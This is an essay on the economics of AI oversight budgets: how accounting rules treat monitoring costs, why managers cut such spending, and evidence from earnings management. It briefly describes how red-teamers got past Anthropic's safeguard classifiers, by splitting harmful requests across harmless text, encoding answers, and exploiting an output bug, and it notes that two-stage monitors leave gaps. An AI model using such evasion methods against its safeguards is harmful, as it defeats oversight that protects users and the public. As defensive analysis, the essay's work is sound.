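# Why companies cut spending on AI oversight, and which accounting structures protect it

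## What AI oversight costs and how company accounts treat it

AI oversight means monitoring AI systems that are already in use and intervening when they cause harm or help someone cause it. Companies that develop large language models oversee their own products, as do the businesses that build on those models, to varying degrees. A company's oversight budget is what it spends on this work. The budget should buy oversight capacity, which is how much AI activity the company can check, how well, and how fast.

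Most of the benefit of AI oversight shows only in rare bad periods. In an ordinary quarter, a company can spend less on oversight without losing sales, so the budget is discretionary, like those for research, training and maintenance. How easily managers can cut it depends partly on when the cost reduces reported profit, and on whether the company can set aside profit in a good year to pay for oversight in a later one.

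### What the budget pays for

Automated monitors do most of the checking, because no company could have people read all the traffic. Many are safeguard classifiers, models that check another model's inputs or outputs for misuse or harm. When they run on every exchange, their cost rises roughly in line with use. So does the cost of keeping logs, which staff can use later to reconstruct what a system did. Human review grows with the number of cases the monitors flag, and a company can reduce that number by raising the threshold for a flag. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes earlier designs that combine weak models, strong models and human reviewers, with the humans as the trusted but expensive part.

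The cost of testing depends less on traffic than on how often the company changes its models and how inventive attackers are. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a Claude model guarded by Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. They offered up to $15,000 for success and estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours. One attack appeared to work universally because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the text. A company that tests only the classifier would miss this kind of fault. Finally, incident response needs staff on call whether or not anything goes wrong, and costs more when something does.

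A fixed dollar budget covers a smaller share of traffic as traffic grows, unless each check becomes cheaper. The cost of a classifier check fell substantially in a year, according to public figures, but comparable figures for reviewers, logs and incident response are hard to find.

### A cheaper budget and a weaker one

Anthropic's classifiers are designed to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give out information it should withhold, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. Sharma and colleagues found that the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased the computing power needed for inference (running the model to answer requests)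 by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the 2026 version, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of roughly 1% on the traffic of one large model, Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add proportionally more to the cost of running a cheaper model.

The cost rose before it fell to the second figure. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the pair of classifiers by scattering a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of text, or by having the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the output together with the input. It was harder to fool and cost 50% more to run. The team then added a cheap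 screen so that the exchange classifier checked only suspicious exchanges. They later replaced that screen with a probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The table gives the results for each system.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
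| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In this test, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The final system was the cheapest and also had the lowest rate of these attacks. Testers found one in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries on the 2025 design. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 queries. Because these counts are small, the evidence that the final system is no weaker is better than the evidence that it is almost four times as strong.

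The saving is substantial because the probe needs very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the second stage.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, is less optimistic about such designs and argues that each saving in monitoring brings a loss elsewhere. In a two-stage system, the strong classifier never checks what the first screen lets through. The paper says OpenAI sometimes runs its more careful safety model asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for it, but such a check may come too late to stop a reply. It also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for outside customers,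 which takes significant computing power. The objection is a fair warning about design, but when human attackers tested Anthropic's whole system, including the first screen, their results did not show the loss.

One company can thus cut its oversight budget by finding a better method and still check as much as before, while another makes the same cut by sampling one exchange in ten, raising its flagging threshold or skipping a round of testing. The spending line looks identical, and only measures of capacity (coverage, detection, speed of response) can distinguish the two. Any rule written in terms of money alone has the same problem. A company bound in 2025 to use 23.7% of its inference computing on classifiers would have had to waste most of that computing a year later.

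### Why a cut reaches profit at once

Company accounts treat spending as either an expense or a capital investment. An expense reduces profit in the period it belongs to. A capital investment buys something useful for years, such as a server. The company records the server as an asset and deducts its cost from profit in instalments over its working life, which is called depreciation.

Companies record most oversight spending as an expense. A reviewer's salary for March pays for checks on March's traffic and creates nothing the company could list as an asset. The same goes for rented computing power. Similarly, most airlines with large fleets expense engine and airframe overhauls as they occur, according to the accounting firm PwC, because the cost across many aircraft is much the same from one period to the next. Some oversight spending does count as investment, including spending on servers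 and, under certain conditions, on software that a company writes for its own use.

The difference matters to a manager looking for savings. Suppose a company makes a pre-tax profit of $10 million in a quarter after spending $4 million on oversight. If it cuts $1 million of spending on reviewers and rented computing, that quarter's profit rises to $11 million. If it instead cancels a $1 million order for servers with a five-year life, the quarter's profit rises by only $50,000, because the price would have been spread over 20 quarters.

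Computing power that the company owns is a partial exception, because depreciation on its chips continues whether they run monitors or serve customers. Switching off a monitor therefore saves little directly beyond electricity. Profit rises further only if the company sells the freed capacity or rents less elsewhere, which it can usually do soon because demand for chips is high.

### Provisions and reserve funds

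An obvious remedy would be to charge the cost of future oversight against profit in good years, so that the money already counts as spent when a bad year comes. People commonly call this setting up a reserve, but in accounting the word "reserve" can mean two quite different things.

A provision is an entry in the accounts. IAS 37, the international standard that covers provisions in most large economies outside the United States, defines them as "liabilities of uncertain timing or amount". A manufacturer that expects $10 million of warranty repairs charges $10 million against this year's profit, rather than waiting until the repairs happen, and records a liability of the same size. This doesn't set any cash aside. The company can still spend the money on dividends or chips, and when the repairs fall due it has to pay for them out of whatever it then has.

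A reserve fund is cash or investments that a company has set aside for a stated purpose. Setting one up does not change profit, because it only exchanges one asset for another. Managers who control the account can take the money back unless the fund is ring-fenced, meaning that a legal or contractual barrier prevents the company from spending it on anything else.

US rules on dismantling industrial plant separate recording a liability from ensuring there is money to pay it. The owner of a power station with a legal duty to dismantle it records a liability. Deloitte's *5.5 Power and Utilities — Non-Nuclear* explains that owners provide separate assurance that the money will be there, using trust funds, insurance policies, letters of credit or surety bonds (a third party's promise to pay if the owner does not). The cost estimate behind that assurance may differ from the recorded liability.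 The same separation applies to public bodies. GASB, which writes accounting standards for US state and local governments, notes that the law sometimes requires them to fund such obligations, and asks them to disclose how they do so.

### Why accounts cannot hold back profit for future oversight

A company cannot record a provision for future oversight, even if it does not try to set aside cash. Under IAS 37, it may record a provision only if a past event has left it with a present obligation, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. Future oversight does not meet the first condition. *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, the IFRS Foundation's summary of the standard, likewise rules out provisions for future operating losses because no obligation exists at the end of the period.

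The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* shows how strict the condition is. In one example, a furnace has a lining that needs replacing every five years, and the current lining has been in use for three. The owner knows roughly when the replacement will be due, but it records no provision because it could stop running the furnace. Instead, it depreciates the current lining over five years and does the same with the next one after paying for it.

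A legal duty to do the work does not change this treatment. In the next example, the law obliges an airline to overhaul its aircraft every three years, but the airline again makes no provision because it could sell the aircraft first. Two further examples are closer to oversight. A financial firm must retrain much of its staff to keep complying with regulation, but it records nothing until the training takes place. A factory owner had to fit smoke filters by 30 June and still has not done so by December. It makes no provision for the filters, but it does make one for any fines it will probably have to pay.

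The last case applies almost directly to AI. If a law required an AI company to monitor its systems and the company failed to, it would record the probable fine as a liability, but not the cost of the monitoring it hadn't done. Warranties work the same way, because the sale itself creates the duty to repair. A provision can therefore cover the consequences of past poor oversight, but not the cost of better oversight next year.

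An AI company probably could not record a provision for future monitoring just by publishing a promise to monitor. In one example, an oil company operates in a country without environmental law, but has published a policy of cleaning up all the contamination it causes and has a record of keeping to it. That record gives people a valid expectation, which creates what accountants call a constructive obligation, so the company records a provision. However, the provision covers land the company has already contaminated, whereas a promise to monitor concerns traffic that has not arrived yet, and the AI company could avoid the cost by withdrawing the system. A promise to compensate people for past incidents would be a better candidate for a provision.

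The International Accounting Standards Board is revising these rules. Its 2024 proposals would split the test for an obligation into three conditions and, according to an IFRS Foundation presentation, would make companies record some provisions earlier. The board was still working on the proposals on 18 November 2026, when it met to discuss levies (IFRS Foundation, 2026). The proposals would still require an obligation to result from a past event, so they seem unlikely to help with oversight.

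US rules now require the same treatment, but they allowed the opposite until more recently. Airlines and some other companies used to accrue for major maintenance in advance. They forecast when an asset would need the work and, according to Compliance Week's *Liability debate ends more ethics training*, gradually built up a liability until it took place. In 2006 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, ended the practice with a staff position known as FSP AUG AIR-1, which amended a guide for airlines but applied to all industries. FASB's *Action Alert No. 06-36* (2006) records the board's decision to extend the ban to interim periods, so companies could no longer spread the cost of a yearly repair across the quarters before it.

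Deloitte's *Accounting Roundup Year in Review* (2006) gives the board's reason. Accruing in advance records a liability before anything has obliged the company to pay, so the entry does not meet the definition of a liability. Any charge based on management's forecasts also raises a practical problem, because managers can estimate high in good years and release the excess in bad ones, showing investors a smooth profit that the business did not earn. Auditors outside the United States object to the entry too. In CPDbox's *Should we create a provision for major overhauling?*, an auditor recalls a small airline that recorded a quarter of its expected overhaul cost as a provision each year. The auditors proposed removing the entire provision.

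The objections are sound for informing investors, but acting on them can reward managers for postponing upkeep. For an overhaul costing $6 million every three years, an airline using the old method charged $2 million a year against profit, so it had recorded the full cost by the time the work was due. Postponing the overhaul did not raise profit unless managers also released the liability, which an auditor would notice. FASB left three methods in place. Under the simplest, direct expense, the airline charges the full $6 million in the year of the work, so postponing it raises that year's profit by $6 million. The other two methods spread the cost of an overhaul, but only after the airline has paid for it. A company cannot use either method for AI oversight, because a month of monitoring leaves no asset whose cost it could spread.

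Regulators can make exceptions for a whole industry, as Spain did when it had banks build up provisions in good years. An AI company has no such exception and cannot create one for itself. To protect money for oversight in a bad year, it needs something outside its ordinary accounts: a law that sets penalties or minimum spending, a contract, or ring-fenced cash.

Some airlines already have a contract of this sort, under which they pay an outside maintenance firm a rate for each hour flown. Under the US guidance that PwC reproduces, the presumption is that the airline records the same expense for each hour over the contract's minimum term, if the maintenance firm actually bears the risk of higher costs and neither side can leave at will. Such an airline cannot raise this quarter's profit by putting off an overhaul, because it owes the hourly fee either way.

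## Why managers cut spending that pays off only in rare bad years

A hypothetical company sells AI agents to other businesses. It has revenue of $400 million a year and an oversight budget of $10 million. A serious incident would cost $600 million, including both the company's own losses and harm to outsiders. The oversight budget lowers the yearly chance of such an incident from 4% to 1%. Late in the year, managers learn that profit will fall $4 million short of its target.

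The budget is worth keeping because it costs $10 million and prevents an expected loss of $18 million a year (3% of $600 million). Managers may still cut it, even if they understand these figures.

### What the budget is worth to the company and its manager

The company gains the full $18 million only if it would pay the full cost of an incident. If half the cost falls on other people, the budget saves the company an expected $9 million, and cutting it raises expected profit by $1 million a year. The company must bear at least 56% of the loss for the budget to save it as much as it costs. Many AI companies may bear a smaller share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images.

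The manager might cut only the $4 million needed to reach the target. If the risk rises in proportion to the cut, from 1% to 2.2%, the expected loss grows by $7.2 million. The company bears half of that, $3.6 million, which is still less than the $4 million it saves.

Managers also change jobs. One who cuts the whole budget and leaves after three years has an 88% chance of seeing no incident (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96). Keeping the budget would have raised that chance only to 97%. Most managers who made the cut would therefore leave with $30 million in savings and no incident.

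Serious incidents are so rare that the company's own history is little help in judging the budget. To show that its yearly risk is below 4% with the budget in place, accepting a 5% chance of being wrong, the company would need 74 years in a row without an incident. If the true risk were 1%, it would have only a 48% chance of going that long without one. A test with a roughly 80% chance of showing that a true risk of 1% is below 4% would take 156 years and allow at most two incidents. Fifty similar companies could gather that much experience in just over three years, but only if they ran comparable systems and shared their records.

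### Harm that the company cannot pay for

A court could hold the company liable for the whole $600 million, but victims cannot collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay everything it owes "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why such a party may take less care. For someone with $30,000, a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000, so a precaution against the larger loss may not seem worth its cost.

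Suppose the example company has assets of $150 million. The oversight budget then saves it an expected $4.5 million a year, less than half the budget's cost. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, keeping the budget makes financial sense only if the company has more than $333 million in assets.

The threshold is lower under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than proper care. If courts accepted the $10 million budget as proper care, spending it would free the company from liability, rather than just making an incident less likely. The budget would then be worth keeping for a company with assets above $250 million. Shavell finds that the threshold is generally lower under negligence. But a court must decide what proper care was, which is difficult when monitoring methods change as fast as they have for AI.

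Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, revisits the analysis for care that costs money. The results change, partly because victims cannot claim money already spent on care. In the example, this lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, from $333 million to $330 million.

Insurance can restore the incentive to fund oversight if the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the price accordingly. Fair premiums for full cover would be $6 million a year with the $10 million oversight budget and $24 million without it. The $18 million saved on premiums would more than pay for the oversight. If the insurer could not tell whether the company had kept the budget, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company could cut the budget at no cost to itself.

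Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of liability insurance for a nuclear plant. If better operator training would not lower the premium, the utility has less reason to pay for the training than if its own $200 million were at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to reduce it otherwise. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne.

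Insurers are still deciding how to treat AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) found that insurers were rewriting cyber policies while it was still unsettled who is liable when an AI system causes a loss by itself. Specialist cover is also appearing, such as Cowbell's policy for businesses that use AI agents, described in *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

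One start-up, Harbor, comes close to meeting Shavell's condition. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Because Harbor would do the monitoring itself, it would know how much monitoring each client has. But it has just raised $10 million, and an incident in the example would cost 60 times that.

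### Rewards for what others can measure

Managers who care about the share price may cut the budget even if the company would bear the whole loss. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why investors may not stop this even if they understand it. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by skipping worthwhile spending. Investors use the reported profit to forecast later profits, but they don't see how managers achieved it.

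Suppose investors expect every company to inflate its profit by $4 million. They subtract $4 million from whatever a company reports, so an honest company looks $4 million less profitable than it is. Everyone would do better if managers stopped inflating and investors stopped subtracting, but any manager could then raise their own company's share price by inflating profit again. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

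Managers in the model stop inflating profit at the point where

c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here c′(b) is how much of next year's profit the manager gives up for the last dollar gained this year, r is the return investors require, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that he or she will sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors put on current profit in their forecasts. If r is 10% and the manager will sell no shares, he or she gives up at most $1.10 for a dollar, which is also the best limit for the company. If the manager will sell a fifth of his or her shares and α is 0.3, the limit doubles to $2.20. Cutting the oversight budget costs an expected $1.80 for each dollar saved, so this manager makes the cut if the loss comes a year later.

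The model depends on outsiders not seeing what managers cut. Investors can easily see spending on a new factory, so managers are least likely to cut that. Reviewers' salaries and rented computing power are usually mixed in with other operating costs, which makes them easier to cut unnoticed. Stein also expects less pressure on start-ups, whose current earnings are a poor guide to their future. If that is right, an established business that uses AI may be more tempted to cut oversight than a young AI developer whose main products do not exist yet.

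Stein's one company example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that financed young technology firms through a subsidiary. Analog recorded the investments at cost, so the firms' running losses did not reduce its own reported profit. In 1985 a new accounting standard required Analog to include those losses in its profit. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's in-house research grew faster than sales. Stein suggests that the old accounting had protected the young firms from pressure on Analog's profit. Analog could have had other reasons for investing less, and the evidence on managers in general comes from later research on earnings targets.

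Bonuses can similarly divert attention within a company. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Each employee has limited attention, so stronger rewards for one task draw it away from the others. For instance, factory workers paid by output may neglect their machines. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards for competing tasks should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer could measure output well.

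A bonus for revenue gives a product manager a reason to neglect oversight, because sales are easy to count and prevented incidents are not. Paying reviewers for each case they close wouldn't solve this, because they could close more cases by looking less closely. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting the work, with strong incentives for the person whose results are easy to measure and weaker ones for the other. An AI company could do this by setting up a separate oversight team. But someone who answers for profit would still set the team's budget, so the split would protect reviewers' attention better than their funding.

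### Results that improve before they get worse

A cut may also seem to work at first. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications. In their account, maintenance and improvement build up a process's capability, which wears away without them. If staff skip maintenance to spend more time on production, output rises at once but capability declines slowly. Supervisors enjoy a "grace period" until breakdowns become more frequent. Repairs then leave even less time for maintenance, so capability declines further.

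Managers can draw the wrong lesson from the early improvement. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager presses employees for six more productive hours a week. They find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager attributes all six hours to greater effort, three times the real increase, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. When capability falls months later, the manager is unlikely to connect the decline with the earlier demand.

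Some parts of AI oversight need regular upkeep, which managers can delay in the same way. A safeguard classifier that nobody updates will still catch familiar attacks, and experienced reviewers will remember their training for some time. Suppose that after a cut, the example company's yearly risk of an incident rises to 2% in the first year, 3% in the second and 4% in the third. A manager who leaves after those three years has a 91% chance of seeing no incident, and the successor takes over a company with four times the original risk.

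*Making the Numbers?*, which presents a model by Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning, starts from research suggesting that firms often benefit when they sacrifice long-term investment to manage earnings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites economic theory that predicts underinvestment when consequences arrive long after decisions, but describes the empirical evidence as scarce. For AI, the claim that delayed consequences lead to underinvestment still rests mostly on theory and on experience in other industries.

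### Dilution: a cut that nobody makes

Oversight can also weaken without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose the example company's agents take one billion actions a year, so that $10 million pays for one cent of oversight per action. If the number of actions doubles and the budget stays the same, spending per action falls to half a cent. After three doublings it is an eighth of a cent, though the accounts still show $10 million a year.

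More use may also create more risk. If risk grows in proportion to use, doubling use would raise the yearly chance of an incident from 1% to 2% even if the oversight budget doubled too. With a flat budget, each action gets half as much oversight. If that halves the share of incidents prevented, the yearly chance rises to 5%, which is higher than the 4% the company would have faced with no oversight before use doubled. Doubling the budget would cost another $10 million and prevent an expected loss of $18 million, the same return as on the first $10 million.

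These figures are based on a constant cost per check. A flat budget would keep up with use if that cost halved whenever use doubled, which is more plausible for classifiers than for human review. A budget set as a fixed share of revenue would help, but revenue grows more slowly than use if the price per action falls. To notice dilution, a company therefore has to track oversight per action as well as the total budget.

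### When a careless rival wins

Oversight costs the example company 2.5% of revenue. A rival of the same size that skips it can charge 2.5% less and make the same profit, at least until an incident. Whether the rival really has lower costs depends on how much of the loss from an incident each company would bear.

| Share of the $600 million loss that each company bears | Careful company: oversight plus expected loss | Rival: expected loss | Company with lower costs, and by how much |
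|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $0 | Rival, by 2.5% of revenue |
| A quarter | $11.5 million | $6 million | Rival, by 1.4% |
| Half | $13 million | $12 million | Rival, by 0.25% |
| All | $16 million | $24 million | Careful company, by 2% |

Matching a 2.5% price cut would cost the careful company $10 million a year, raising its shortfall from $4 million to $14 million whether or not it kept the oversight budget. The company would still weigh the budget's $10 million cost against its share of an $18 million benefit. But the rival's prices would make it much harder to wait for that benefit, and a company with thin margins might not survive long enough to see it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes early airlines with thin margins that sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive.

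Customers can reverse the pressure to cut oversight if they can see a cut and care about it. Assume that each lost dollar of sales costs the example company 50 cents of profit. If cutting oversight drove away customers who account for 5% of revenue, the company would lose the $10 million it had saved, even if it bore none of the loss from an incident. Insurers can have a similar effect when customers insist that suppliers carry full cover. The rival would then pay a $24 million premium, while the careful company would pay $16 million for its premium and oversight together.

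*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can encourage firms to invest in safety. In the paper's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of any accidents. A firm that invests in safety lowers its cost per sale and takes business from its rivals, so firms generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because its improvements help every firm, but it recovers only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates. Minimum safety rules raise investment, though strict ones lower profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

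The firms in Tsoy's model belong in the last row of the table, since accidents reduce their own profits. The model covers frequent, smaller errors rather than catastrophes, and assumes that accidents grow in proportion to use. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice every week will probably hear about it from customers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is more pessimistic about AI developers, warning that those who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. The two accounts are compatible, because customers who can judge a chatbot's everyday mistakes may be unable to judge how well its developer guards against a rare disaster.

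### Cuts that remove waste

Some cuts are good management. Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who thought investor pressure helps restrain managers from spending shareholders' money on projects they like. Stein notes that companies tend to reduce both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, which are takeovers funded largely with borrowed money. This pattern fits Jensen's view and Stein's equally well.

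Ordinary accounts cannot show whether managers are holding back on such spending, because the items that are easiest to cut are also the least clearly separated. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, but this could mean either that managers have no reason to hold back or that they approve only exceptionally profitable projects, which investors should welcome even more.

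High spending doesn't prove that a company has high capacity. Repenning and Sterman describe a 1991 study of the chemicals company Du Pont. Relative to what its plants were worth, its maintenance bill was 10–30% higher than those of the best companies in the industry, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. Du Pont's maintenance team traced the problem to earlier cuts in planned maintenance, which had left mechanics busy with breakdowns. A manager could have taken the same figures as proof of waste and cut the maintenance budget. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average at plants that adopted the team's programme of planned maintenance, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Better-run plants may have been quicker to adopt the programme, but the result suggests that spending can fall while capacity improves.

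The savings often followed a period of higher costs. When an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but its pumps eventually ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers also rose before it fell. An immediate saving with no new method to explain it deserves more suspicion.

The best evidence would come from testing oversight before and after a cut. Staff at the example company could insert harmful test cases into ordinary traffic and count how many the monitors catch. About 200 cases before the cut and 200 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. This could take days, whereas learning the same sort of thing from incidents would take 156 years. The company would also have to check that it still monitored as much traffic and responded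 as quickly. Because of the grace period, it should repeat the test some months later. The later test should use new kinds of attack, since monitors that nobody has updated may still catch the old ones.

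## Earnings targets and the cuts made to meet them

Managers who are about to miss a profit target can close the gap in two ways. One is accruals management, which means adjusting accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. The other is real earnings management, which means changing what the company does, for instance by postponing maintenance. Cutting an oversight budget to reach a target would be real earnings management. The evidence that managers make such cuts comes from other kinds of spending, mainly research, and from records of injured workers and recalled products.

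### What finance executives say they would do

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of finance executives at 401 companies and in-depth interviews with 20 executives. The survey asked what the company might do if profit looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter. Of 304 respondents, 79.9% agreed that they would reduce discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value. Only 7.9% would change accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can question an accounting policy but cannot easily challenge an ordinary business decision.

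In the interviews, 15 of the 20 executives thought every company would or should take such steps, as long as the sacrifice was not too large. Their examples included postponing hiring, deferring maintenance, and delaying or cancelling software spending.

Another question tested how much value respondents would give up to meet an earnings target. A project would earn 16% a year, the company's cost of capital was 12%, and analysts expected profit of $1.90 a share. Starting the project would reduce this quarter's profit by 10 cents a share.

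| Profit per share without the project | Profit per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally valuable in every row, but the probability of pursuing it drops by 21 percentage points when it would make the company miss the forecast. The last row surprised Graham and colleagues, who expected a company already 50 cents short to have little reason to hold back. It suggests that a company may cut a worthwhile budget even when it can no longer meet its target.

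Technology companies were more willing than others to cut discretionary spending (90% compared with 79%), though the sample included few of them. Private companies gave much the same answer as public ones, although they have no share price to protect.

These are answers to a hypothetical question, and only about one in ten of the executives approached replied. The question also groups maintenance with advertising, so the 80% includes executives who would cut only advertising. But Graham and colleagues suspect that people under-report decisions that destroy value. The survey is good evidence that executives regard such cuts as normal, and weaker evidence of how often they make them.

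### Looking for cuts in published accounts

An outsider can see what a company spent but not what it would have spent without a target to meet. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, estimated the missing figure from other companies in the same industry and year, using the regression

DISEXPₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = α₀ + α₁ (1 / Aₜ₋₁) + β (Sₜ₋₁ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

DISEXP is discretionary spending, which here means research, advertising, and selling, general and administrative costs. The last category often includes training and maintenance. A is total assets, S is sales and t is the year. The regression finds the values of α₀, α₁ and β that best fit each industry and year. A company's "abnormal" spending is ε, the difference between what it spent and what the equation predicts. Roychowdhury used the previous year's sales because a company that inflated this year's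 sales would otherwise seem to have underspent.

Averaged over all industries and years, α₀ is 0.152, α₁ is 2.75 (with assets in millions of dollars) and β is 0.160. For the example company from the previous section, with assets of $150 million and sales of $400 million last year, the equation predicts discretionary spending of about $89 million. If the company would have spent exactly that but cuts $4 million from oversight, its abnormal spending is −$4 million, or −2.7% of assets. Cutting $4 million from advertising would produce the same number. If the company counts its monitoring as a cost of sales, the cut does not show up in the measure.

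Roychowdhury applied the method to 21,758 company-years between 1987 and 2001. In 503 of them, the company reported a profit of between zero and 0.5% of its assets, barely avoiding a loss. Abnormal spending in this group was lower than in the rest of the sample by 5.91% of assets. The difference shrank to 1.78% of assets when the comparison included only companies whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets.

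The smaller figure is safer because it leaves out companies with extreme results, but it may be slightly too low if some of the remaining companies had also cut spending to reach a target. Two groups of companies that reported modest losses also spent unusually little. They may have tried to avoid a loss and failed, or simply economised in a bad year.

### Which investors make cuts more likely

Shareholders can restrain these cuts or encourage them. Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies that could reverse a fall in profit by cutting research spending. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned a large share of the company. They were more likely to make it when an extremely large share belonged to institutions that trade often and buy stocks that have recently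 risen. Roychowdhury also found less real earnings management at companies with more institutional shareholders.

A later study, *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, tested the point using companies that joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Those that gained more short-term shareholders on joining tended to cut long-term investment and have higher short-term profits. Their share prices rose for a time and then fell back.

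Patient shareholders would probably protect spending on AI oversight less than spending on research. American companies normally report research spending on its own line, so a large investor can notice a cut and ask about it. They rarely report oversight spending separately, and Stein's theory predicts that managers will cut spending that investors can't see.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

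Workplace safety is a closer comparison, since it also depends on supervision whose value shows only when something goes wrong. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with analysts' profit forecasts, using more than 35,000 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They compared companies that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, with those that missed it or beat it by more.

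The median rate of recorded injuries was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that just met earnings forecasts and 3.69 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjustment for other differences between the companies, the rate was 5% to 15% higher at those that just met forecasts. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

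They found signs of two causes. Injuries were higher at these companies when discretionary spending per employee was abnormally low, which fits cuts to supervision and training. This evidence is indirect, because companies report safety spending as part of their general overheads. Injuries also rose with workload. An extra 10% of output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries than at other companies. In Magelssen (2017), *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, Ozel suggests that people who have to work harder may skip safety procedures themselves. The people who review an AI system's flagged cases could do the same if managers raised their quotas, and this would not appear in the oversight budget.

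The effect was weaker under three conditions. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence, since unions negotiate safety rules and help enforce them. Rates were 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. A poor safety record raises a company's premium, and costs it more where premiums are already high. The effect was also weaker at companies that did a lot of business with government, which can refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. Neither of the two measured differences is large enough by itself to cancel the overall increase of roughly 12%.

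The insurance result fits Shavell's argument about insurers that can see how careful a company is, but doesn't prove it, because states with high premiums may differ in other ways.

### Other harms that follow the same pattern

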